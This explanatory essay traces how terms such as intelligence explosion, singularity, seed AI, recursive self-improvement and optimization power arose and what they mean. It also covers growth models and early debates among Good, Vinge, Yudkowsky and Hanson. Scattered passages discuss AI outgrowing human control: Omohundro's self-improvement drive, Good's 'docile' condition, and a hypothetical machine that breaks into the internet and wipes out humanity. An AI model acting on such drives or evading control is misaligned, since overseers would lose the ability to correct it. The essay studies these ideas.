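# The vocabulary of AI risk and self-improving AI: where the terms came from, what they mean and how they shaped the debate

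## What do these terms name, and who coined them?

"Intelligence explosion", "seed AI", "recursive self-improvement" and "takeoff" are all terms for the possibility that AI systems will do the work of designing AI systems, and that progress in AI will then produce further progress. "Intelligence explosion" dates from 1965. Philosophers, economists and company executives now use all four terms, often to mean different things. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) compared definitions from 1965 to June 2026 and found that most terms in this literature appeared only once. "Intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" are among the few that caught on.

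### The people and the places

Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965, while he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (some archives date it to 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to lead to an "intelligence explosion". People now use his phrase mostly as a warning, but Good opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea to before the 1965 paper. It reports that Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would outstrip people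 and take control, and that Good described the explosion in 1959.

"Singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of the idea in print. The version people cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium ten years later. It uses the word for the point at which our old models of the world stop working because something more intelligent than people is driving events. Vinge knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in human history decades before, but thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before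 2005 or after 2030.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's Singularity for two weeks on the Extropians email list, and Vinge and a nineteen-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky took part. Two years later Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first meant to speed AI up, but came to see machines more capable than people as a danger, and the institute's work changed with his views. He coined "seed AI" for an AI built to understand and modify itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the origin of "recursive self-improvement" is unclear, but that the term plausibly began with him too, in 2001. After Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference in December 2012, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to avoid brand confusion (MIRI,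 2013).

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was the other main participant in the early arguments. He and Yudkowsky both wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued in late 2008 about "foom", the informal word for a very fast takeoff driven by self-improvement. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the later debate took place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the vocabulary to a much larger public.

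The newest users of these terms are the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported in September that leading labs regard self-improving AI as near. Outside organisations test some of the companies' claims. The most important for this subject is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how fast their abilities are changing.

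### Mechanism, outcome, speed, threshold

Self-improvement is a mechanism that can run quickly or slowly and may lead nowhere, while an intelligence explosion is one possible outcome. "Takeoff", described as "hard", "fast", "soft" or "slow", refers to how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. "Superintelligence" refers to a threshold of ability, whatever route leads there, and the world could in principle cross it without self-improving AI. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks, close interfaces between people and machines, and improvements to human biology.

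Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. A claim about the mechanism can be tested with experiments that check whether the AI made a change and whether that change made it better at making the next one. A claim about speed needs measurements of ability at two dates, on a scale where the difference between them is meaningful. A claim about a threshold needs a test and a pass mark. A claim about the outcome is harder to support because nobody can observe an explosion in advance. The evidence has to combine a model of growth with measurements of how strong the feedback is, and the conclusion depends heavily on the model.

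Writers in the field often combine several kinds of meaning in one term. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at the Singularity Institute, describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This definition includes a starting threshold, a speed and an outcome, but doesn't specify a mechanism. A term can also change from one kind of meaning to another. Vinge used "Singularity" for the arrival of something we cannot model. By 2021 the economist William Nordhaus, as Cunningham records, was using it for the moment when economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

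A dispute in November 2026 involved these distinctions, though few of the people in it put it that way. METR had studied Anthropic from the inside. Its finding about speed, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, was that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR also attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". This claim is about mechanism and is harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Some sceptics answered that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities, which would be a different mechanism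 behind the same speed. Readers who said the study made them feel physically ill feared an outcome, which neither finding establishes.

### What the "self" could be

A conventional program consists of source code, which a programmer writes and can read, and which a program could in principle read and edit too. A modern language model also has source code, but nearly all of its ability lies in its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. A large model has billions of weights, which are set by training rather than written by hand. Training code feeds data to the model, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

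The release of "open-weight" models shows that a model's code, weights and training can be separated in practice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer releases the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that the developer need not release the training data or training code, so a person can have a complete working model without most of what produced it.

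A system that "improves itself" might be editing the code that runs it, changing its own weights, or improving the process that will train another model later. It might also be changing its harness, which is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including its standing instructions, its tools, its stored memory and the code that decides when it stops. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,250 research papers and finds the word "self" applied to very different activities. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and redrafts its own answer while its weights stay frozen, so the improvement disappears when the session ends. STaR trains a model on reasoning that the model itself produced, so the gain persists in the weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own code. Other systems do AI research, which may improve a different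 system. The paper also lists the evaluator, the test or judge that decides which version is "better", as a possible target of improvement.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for nearly all of these loops, including AI that designs better chips. This broad usage is convenient for studying the overall dynamics, but evidence that one loop works is only weak evidence that the others do. For example, a model that can make small improvements to its own harness may not be able to train a better model.

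### Recursion and feedback

In programming, a recursive function is one that calls itself. The standard example is the factorial. To compute the factorial of 4, the function multiplies 4 by the factorial of 3, which it computes by calling itself, and so on down to 1, where it returns 1 and the calls stop. Each call works on a smaller problem than the last, so the function is guaranteed to reach this stopping point. Running the function does not change it or make it any better at computing factorials.

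Feedback is a looser idea. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as a system whose current outputs become its future inputs, and they say most technologies arguably have one. A feedback loop can dampen a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off once the room is warm. It can also amplify one, as when a microphone picks up sound from the speaker it is connected to, the speaker plays that sound louder, and the microphone picks it up again.

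Recursive self-improvement is far more like microphone feedback than a recursive factorial function, since the problem does not shrink at each step and there is no built-in stopping point. "Recursive" adds a condition to "feedback", which Wen (2026) states in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a separate survey with the same main title. A gain in the system has to make it better at producing further gains, so repeated optimization alone is not enough. For example, a chess program that plays a million games against itself under a fixed learning rule improves at chess by learning from its own play. This is feedback, but the program is no better at learning at the end than at the start. According to Wen, existing studies show systems improving how they produce later updates in limited settings, but do not yet show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

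### How much feedback makes an explosion?

Suppose that the stronger condition holds and research capability does raise the rate at which research capability grows. One equation is enough to show how much remains open:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is research capability as a multiple of its value today, and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant c sets the basic pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly capability speeds its own growth. With p = 0 there is no feedback, because I^0 is 1 whatever I is. Doubling capability doubles the speed of progress with p = 1, but raises it by only about 41% with p = 0.5. Setting c = 1 per year and starting with I = 1 gives every case the same initial pace.

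| p | I after 1 year | I after 1.9 years | Growth rate at 1.9 years | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 34% a year | straight line |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 51% a year | quadratic |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 100% a year | exponential |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | 2,000% a year | infinite at year 2 |

The last row looks like a misprint, so here is the calculation. For p = 1.5 the solution is I = 1/(1 − t/2)², with t in years. At t = 1.9 this gives 1/0.05², or 400, and at t = 2 the denominator is zero, so I has no finite value. For p = 0.5 the solution is I = (1 + t/2)², which gives 1.95², or about 3.8, at t = 1.9 and keeps rising but stays finite at every t.

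In the p = 0.5 row, feedback nearly doubles the amount of capability gained per year, from 1 to 1.95, but the growth rate, which starts at 100% a year in all four cases, falls by about half. An observer of that system could truthfully report that AI was speeding up AI research, even though no explosion would follow. Early data would not settle whether one was coming, because after a year the first three rows range only from 2.0 to 2.7, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide.

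Readers need not take the infinity literally, and Ord, who uses the same equation with different letters, is not sure that anyone in the field does. The usual view is that some limit takes over before the critical date, though the curve may fit well for a long time until then. Ord also points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while real AI systems improve in steps, some of them months long. If the p = 1.5 system updates only once every six months, each time adding half a year's growth at its current speed, it reaches only about 8.8 at year 2. Ord proves that capability can never become infinite in finite time if the steps have a fixed length, however much each one adds. For capability to become infinite, the length of the steps would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

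Another difficulty is that p depends on the scale used to measure I. If the logarithm of I is plotted instead of I, exponential growth becomes a straight line, and p changes from 1 to 0 even though the underlying growth is the same. Ord calls it "remarkably unclear" what the capability variable should stand for, and benchmark scores have no natural scale.

Economists try to get round this by estimating the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask by what percentage the pace of algorithmic progress rises when the level of algorithms rises by one percent. This figure plays the role of p. Below 1, progress fizzles out unless outside inputs such as researchers or computing power keep growing. At 1 it is exponential, and above 1 they call it self-sustaining acceleration. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1. AI adds a second loop,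 because better algorithms make more capable models, which help find better algorithms. But the sum of the two loops must still exceed 1 for self-sustaining acceleration, and it can fall again if human labour, computing power or data runs short.

They roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual effect at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. They think this figure has been rising, but they stress how uncertain both the data and the model are.

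## What did "recursive self-improvement" first mean?

The argument that people now associate with "recursive self-improvement" is almost forty years older than the phrase. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an early version. Good reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

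A footnote defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. In 1962, then, Good used the word to describe the rate of scientific progress compared with the past, whether or not that progress led to further progress.

### Good's argument in four steps

By 1965 the thing that explodes is intelligence. Good also replaced the lizard with something closer to a deduction:

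1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps if "better" means better than people could design. For step 4, each new machine must also design a better one in turn, and the gains must stay large and arrive quickly. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a machine that scores 110. That machine designs one that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and each gain is half the one before. The series never ends and every machine outdoes its designer, but no machine ever reaches 120, so steps 1 to 3 can all hold without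 an explosion.

Good did not say how to measure "better", how large the gains would be or how long each generation would take. But in his 1962 chapter he had allowed for a "ceiling" on machine intelligence, though he thought it unlikely. In a note to the chapter, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can. If there was a ceiling, he thought the main hope of an explosion lay in specially bred men and women.

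In both versions, the machine designs another machine, as a person would, and does not need to change itself. Self-improvement comes up only in an aside in 1962, where Good worries that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His solution is to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He treated a machine that designs its successor as the normal case. That is close to what AI companies in 2026 usually mean by recursive self-improvement, and further from what the phrase meant when it was new.

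Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile" enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He didn't explain how to make it docile. Most of the 1965 paper is about a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning, because he thought that designing such a machine required a better understanding of the brain or of thought.

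### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge quoted Good's argument in 1993 and credited him with capturing "the essence of the runaway", but thought he had ignored its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge supported the runaway with an analogy. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection does, because solutions have to be tried in the real world. People can try them in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected a similar jump once machines could run these mental trials as simulations, faster than people can. The analogy gives a reason to expect one large increase in speed, but it does not show that the increase would repeat. Step 4 of Good's argument has the same gap.

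Vinge also leaves it unclear what has to happen for the Singularity to have arrived. He writes that superhuman intelligence is its "essence", but a few pages later he gives the same role to an "intellectual runaway". A machine could be cleverer than any person and still fail to build anything cleverer than itself. The point at which our models fail also depends on whose models they are, since a better forecaster would reach it later. Vinge uses "superhuman" in a weak sense, for a humanlike mind that runs very fast, and in a strong sense, for a mind of a different quality. He finds the strong sense hard to describe, but he doubts that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

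Vinge was more specific about how the Singularity might fail to arrive. If the brain were far more powerful than most researchers believed, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because people would not be able to automate the complex design work that further progress required. That makes automated design a condition for the runaway, but he never named this mechanism.

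The meaning of "Singularity" soon drifted. In a March 2000 letter to the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky complained that the magazine had used the word for the rapid pace of technological change. He later reposted the letter in the email *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). By his account, the word had first referred to a mathematical function going to infinity, then to the centre of a black hole, then to a breakdown in our ability to understand the future, and had now returned to infinities. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave two definitions of his own. The "old" one was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, while the Singularity as a goal was the existence of at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

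### Seed AI

Computer scientists had wanted programs that improve themselves since the field began. The 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, had self-improvement on its agenda, according to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007). Over the next half century, attempts to build a system that could keep learning and improving indefinitely failed, and the belief that one was possible came to be called the "bootstrap fallacy".

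"Seed AI" was Yudkowsky's name for a design that he thought would succeed. The earliest documented use is in his email *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which announced a half-finished online book on 7 September 1998. The book's alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs" and "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences". He had started it because the philosopher Max More challenged the claim that AI of human ability implies AI of more than human ability. The term therefore came out of a dispute about the weak point in Good's argument, which Yudkowsky tried to fix with engineering.

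In *Re: AI*, an email of November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) gave the clearest early definition of "seed AI" and claimed to have invented the term. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or is clever enough to create nanotechnology. His correspondent had thought "seed AI" was a showy name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Yudkowsky (1999) granted in his reply, *Re: seed AI*, that researchers in that field might have reinvented the term with a completely different meaning.

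Good began with a machine that already surpasses every person, but the seed AI in *The Plan to Singularity* is "initially dumber than human" and has to surpass human ability by rewriting itself. It must be good at programming itself while it is still worse than people at most things. Yudkowsky's best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that looked for new rules of thumb, including rules for finding more of them. By his account, it had shown promise in fields from game-playing to circuit design. This is some evidence that a program can find things its author had not, but not that it can keep rewriting itself until it reaches human level.

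"Seed AI" began as the name of a project Yudkowsky wanted to complete. He thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a seed AI finished first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. In the email where he defined the term, he wrote that he was certainly not worried about such a system becoming humanity's nemesis.

### When the phrase appeared

In May 2000, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) announced a new version of the book and described its subject as "a self-improving or 'seed' AI", without yet using the word "recursive". That word appears in a notice from Yudkowsky on the news page of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promoted nanotechnology. The notice reported that his Singularity Institute had obtained tax-exempt status and explained seed AI as AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and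 recursive self-improvement".

The notice is undated. The page lists the newest items first, and the notice appears above an item advertising a webcast on 22 February 2001, so it probably dates from the first half of that year. This makes it the earliest documented use of the exact phrase.

Surveys often give a later source for the phrase. In Cunningham's list of definitions, it first appears in Yudkowsky's chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he wrote around 2002 and published in 2007. The definition of seed AI quoted from that chapter uses the same words as the notice, so 2007 is about six years too late for the phrase's origin.

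The date of 2001 is less certain. An earlier use could easily exist in the mailing-list archives or in one of the long drafts of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky also took some time to settle on the phrase, writing of "self-enhancing" intelligences in 1998 and still using "recursively self-enhancing" in February 2002. The evidence suggests that he was using the phrase by 2001 and that it grew out of the wording he had used since 1998. Nobody has produced an earlier example from another writer.

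The same notice also uses the term "Friendly AI", explained as "goal architectures for benevolence", and so presents self-improvement and benevolence as two parts of one design. A few months later, in June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) covered the idea at full length. Friendliness is a stronger requirement than Good's "docile", because a docile machine tells people how to control it, whereas a Friendly one has goals that make it benevolent. The Institute still planned to build the first transhuman AI itself, but it was also beginning to promote Friendly AI to other projects.

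Later writers combined these separately coined terms into a single story. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) presents seed AI as the starting point, recursive self-improvement as the route and the Singularity as the destination. The terms are less tightly connected in the original texts. Vinge's Singularity could arrive through better links between people and computers, without a seed AI, and a seed AI might run out of hardware before it produced anything Vinge would have recognised as a Singularity.

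### The narrow sense

An exchange three years before the phrase appeared shows most clearly what "recursive" added. Hanson had objected that people have long been improving themselves, so we should be able to learn something from history about how fast intelligence grows. In the email *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that a seed AI's self-improvement has a different structure. When evolution improves humans, "B" optimizes "A". If people took control of their own genetics, A would be improving the B that improves A. With a seed AI, "C" optimizes itself.

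In the email *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) turned this into a distinction between "weakly" and "strongly" self-improving processes. Human culture is his example of a weak process. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but it has not altered the hardware of human intelligence that produces it. Biological evolution is weak in the same way, because genes grew more complex without changing the basic character of natural selection. In both cases, an outside process that is already powerful acts on a growing store of material without becoming more powerful itself. In a strongly self-improving process, the process that makes the improvements is also improved by them.

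Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement" was published on 1 December 2008, during the debate with Hanson that the two later collected as a book. In the post, the term means that an AI rewrites the algorithm it is running, including the part that works out how to rewrite algorithms. The level that makes the improvements is therefore also the level being improved. In every earlier case some level stayed fixed, and Yudkowsky came to call it the protected level.

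A programmer who makes better tools doesn't meet this standard. Suppose a job takes her eight hours, four spent thinking and four waiting for tests to run. A tool that halves the waiting cuts the job to six hours, and another that halves it again cuts it to five. No number of such tools can cut it below four hours, because none of them speeds up her thinking. The AI Yudkowsky described has no such limit, since its thinking is also code that it can rewrite. The contrast is less clear in practice, because some tools do help people think. In 1998 Yudkowsky himself had cited writing and the printing press as aids to intelligence that had sharply accelerated progress.

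Simply applying a program to itself does not help much either. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler makes those instructions faster. If it compiles its own source code, the new copy may run faster, but it produces the same output as before, so a second round gains nothing. Like the chess program that plays itself under a fixed learning rule, the compiler gets no better at finding improvements.

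Yudkowsky concluded from this structure that steady progress at a human pace would be extremely unlikely. *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues, in LessWrong's summary for a rerun of the post, that a process good at developing other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when someone turns it on itself. To see why this might be so, suppose each rewrite doubles the AI's speed and the first one takes eight hours.

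- If every rewrite needs the same amount of work, they take 8, 4, 2 and 1 hours, and so on. The total never exceeds 16 hours, however many rewrites there are.
- If each needs twice as much work as the last, they all take eight hours, and progress is a steady exponential.
- If each needs three times as much work as the last, they take 8, 12, 18 and 27 hours, and the twenty-first takes about three years.

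Steady progress requires the difficulty to grow by a factor of exactly two, and even a small departure from two eventually leads to a runaway or a near-standstill. But the calculation assumes that the factor never changes. If the easy rewrites come first, the AI could improve quickly for a while and then slow down. If the factor stays near two, moderate progress can last a long time. "Flatline or FOOM" is therefore a claim about how difficulty changes from one rewrite to the next, and it does not follow simply from an AI rewriting itself.

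In 2002 Yudkowsky had been more careful, warning that it was not safe to assume a recursively self-enhancing mind would grow at least exponentially early on, or at most exponentially later. At that point "recursion" referred to a mind changing itself, and how fast it would improve was an open question.

### Two other vocabularies

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system that fits the narrow sense almost perfectly, though he didn't describe its self-improvement as an explosion. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a program for acting in the world, a measure of success that it tries to maximise, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and the available information about its environment. Alongside its ordinary work, it searches for a proof that rewriting some of its code would score higher on its measure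 of success than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite. The change can affect any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI treats the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of one. This is fair for the self-rewriting, but the two designs test changes differently. Yudkowsky's seed AI relies on its understanding of its own code, which could be wrong. The Gödel machine needs a proof, so if its axioms are true, it never makes a change that it should have expected to do harm. But it may also never change at all. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so some useful rewrites may be impossible to prove. Others may have proofs that take too long to find. A system can therefore be fully self-referential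 and still not accelerate. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine but tests its changes by experiment instead of proving them.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used "self-improving AI" much more broadly. In a 2007 talk that Cunningham quotes, he defined it as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself in order to improve. He added that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, so his discussion "applies to all AIs". The reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater ability, so a program designed to win at chess has a reason to improve its chess code even if nobody gave it the goal of self-improvement. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) includes self-improvement among several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless designers counteracted them.

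Omohundro's argument does not show that a system that wants to improve itself would be able to. A chess program may have no model of its own code and no permission to edit it, and many AI systems are not rational in the sense his argument needs. His "all AIs" is therefore better read as a claim about advanced systems that pursue goals. A seed AI is a particular design, and people who think it is dangerous can decline to build one. But if Omohundro was right, an advanced system built to pursue an entirely different goal could also come to want to rewrite itself, even if that goal was harmless.

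## What is an optimization process, and can its power be measured?

Good never explained how to tell whether one machine is "better" than another. Without a way to tell, nobody can check whether a chain of self-improvements is speeding up or slowing to a stop. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed an answer based on "optimization". In mathematics and computing, optimization means searching for the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value, such as the shortest route through twenty towns. Yudkowsky used the word much more broadly, defining an optimization process as anything that steers the world into a small, preferred part of what was possible. The smaller that part is, the more powerful the process.

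### Why not just say "intelligence"?

Yudkowsky wanted a term that would not make people picture a human mind, because he had made that mistake himself. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls that in 2002 he thought he was writing about AI and opposing attempts to model it on people, but he was still looking to the human brain for inspiration. His subject at the time was how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he saw a sharp contrast between blind natural selection and human foresight. He dates the end of his "folly" to when he grasped the general idea of an optimization process.

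Blind natural selection and human foresight both produce things that chance would almost never produce. If you shuffled the atoms of a butterfly or a car at random for many times the age of the universe, you would not get another one. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, a post of 23 June 2008, Yudkowsky treated natural selection and human thought as two cases of one phenomenon, an idea he later used in his argument about how fast AI might improve. *What Is the Singularity Summit*, an introduction to the Singularity Institute's conference, likewise divides history into an era of natural selection, an era of human thought, and an era of whatever more powerful process human thought designs.

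The new term also let Yudkowsky avoid the old objection that a machine cannot be "really intelligent" because it is only a machine. In *Optimization* (2008), he replied that if a machine broke into the internet, built molecular nanotechnology and wiped out humanity, it would not matter whether it was "really intelligent". He thought the idea of a powerful optimization process was enough to discuss large-scale harm or benefit. The term also does not imply that the process aims at anything people would call good. Natural selection, for example, is powerful but is not directed at the welfare of the animals it shapes.

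He wrote "process" rather than "optimizer" because the thing that does the steering often has no clear boundaries. Building a nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. This made the term flexible, but it became harder to say whose power anyone was measuring.

### Counting in bits

To compute the measure, list the possible outcomes and rank them by how much the process prefers them. Then find what share of them rank at least as high as the outcome that actually happened:

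optimization power = −log2(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

If a lock has 10,000 possible codes and only one opens it, the share of codes that work is 0.0001 and the score is 13.3 bits. Each additional bit halves the share, so a score of 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

The outcome does not have to be the best one available. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to Optimization*, works through three coin flips where the aim is to get as many heads as possible. There are eight equally likely results:

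| Heads | Results at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 |

Yudkowsky made the same point about a Toyota Corolla. The car is highly optimized, because almost every other arrangement of its parts is worse, but it isn't optimal, since better cars are possible.

Scores for independent problems add up. Opening two such locks means hitting one combination in 100 million, which scores 26.6 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a fuller account from that October, pointed out that a machine's total doubles if it solves the same kind of puzzle twice, although the machine is no stronger than before. The total is closer to a record of work done than to a rating of the machine, and the commenter suggested using the expected score on a single attempt instead.

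Yudkowsky also read the score as a measure of surprise, meaning how improbable the outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. He therefore took a high score as strong evidence that something was. Another commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with statistical significance, because the outcome's probability without an optimizer matters only in comparison with its probability with one. A 10-bit outcome happens by chance about once in a thousand tries, but if the only optimizer that could be responsible always achieves at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that it was not involved.

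### The locksmith and the machine

Suppose a skilled locksmith listens to the mechanism and opens the lock with the first code she enters. A machine opens an identical lock by trying codes in turn, which takes about 5,000 tries on average. Both score 13.3 bits. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, immediately pointed out that if the measure leaves out time, cost and the number of attempts, the "best" method will usually be to try everything. He doubted that "power" was the right name for such a quantity and asked what use it was.

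Yudkowsky answered by separating power from intelligence. He defined power as the ability to shape the world and intelligence as *efficient* optimization, which he suggested measuring by dividing the power by the resources used. He called evolution stupid by human standards, even though no engineer could build a butterfly, because evolution needs millions of species and vast stretches of time to do what it does. The distinction also explains his reply to a reader who complained that a man would become less intelligent if he lost his limbs. Yudkowsky said the man would lose power, but must be very intelligent if he could still bend the world to his wishes.

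The division works only after someone decides which resource to count. Per try, the locksmith gets 13.3 bits and the machine less than 0.003. But if she spends ten minutes listening and the machine tests 100 codes a second, the machine needs 50 seconds on average and is twelve times as efficient per second. Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources made little sense. He proposed using a production function from economics, which describes how output on a task changes as each input changes. He admitted it would be hard to say which inputs count as "intelligence". A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, which Yudkowsky published two posts later, added that what counts as a resource depends on the goal, because using something up matters only if you could have used it for something else you want.

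Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that a tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope that leads straight to the best point. A larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit if the slopes lead away from it. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero in a space with 1,000 coordinates, each of which can take 1,024 values. Only one of the 2^10,000 points is best, so a program that sets every coordinate to zero scores 10,000 bits. Adding coordinates raises the score without making the problem any harder. Measuring efficiency by dividing the score by the resources used doesn't answer the objection, because the program uses almost none and so looks even better.

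Yudkowsky replied that people call a problem easy when their own minds do the work without visible effort. A sufficiently intelligent programmer might find writing a chess program as strong as IBM's Deep Blue as simple as adding a column of numbers, but the program would be just as good at chess. He distinguished how hard a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. By the same logic, one should compare the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue rather than its programmers, who did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked.

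Legg was not persuaded, and he had the stronger argument on this point. Yudkowsky had introduced the number as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and Goetz's program is not a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. The number describes how far an outcome departs from chance. That is a coherent thing to measure, but you can't learn much from it about the system that produced the outcome unless you also know how that system copes with other problems.

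By October Yudkowsky had added that condition, and defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a person can watch both and learn from them. His definition was close to existing ones. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites several from a catalogue of 71 that Legg had compiled. Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition includes the best use of limited resources, including time. Muehlhauser and Salamon took up the efficiency condition in 2012. They reasoned that if two agents are equally able to get what they want, the one that needs far less computing time is optimizing more intelligently.

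None of this fully separates intelligence from other advantages. Hanson asked what distinguished Yudkowsky's concept from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. A later commenter imagined telling the village idiot the password to a huge abandoned bank account. The idiot could then achieve far more than Einstein, with little effort and in many areas of life, but nobody would call him more intelligent. You could count the password or the money as a resource and divide optimization power by it, but you would first have to decide which advantages belong to the mind and which to its circumstances.

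### Who chooses the goal and the alternatives?

The formula needs a ranking of outcomes, which we have to supply. Hanson first objected that unless we narrow down what a system might prefer, we can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference. He found it interesting that this rarely seems to cause trouble in practice.

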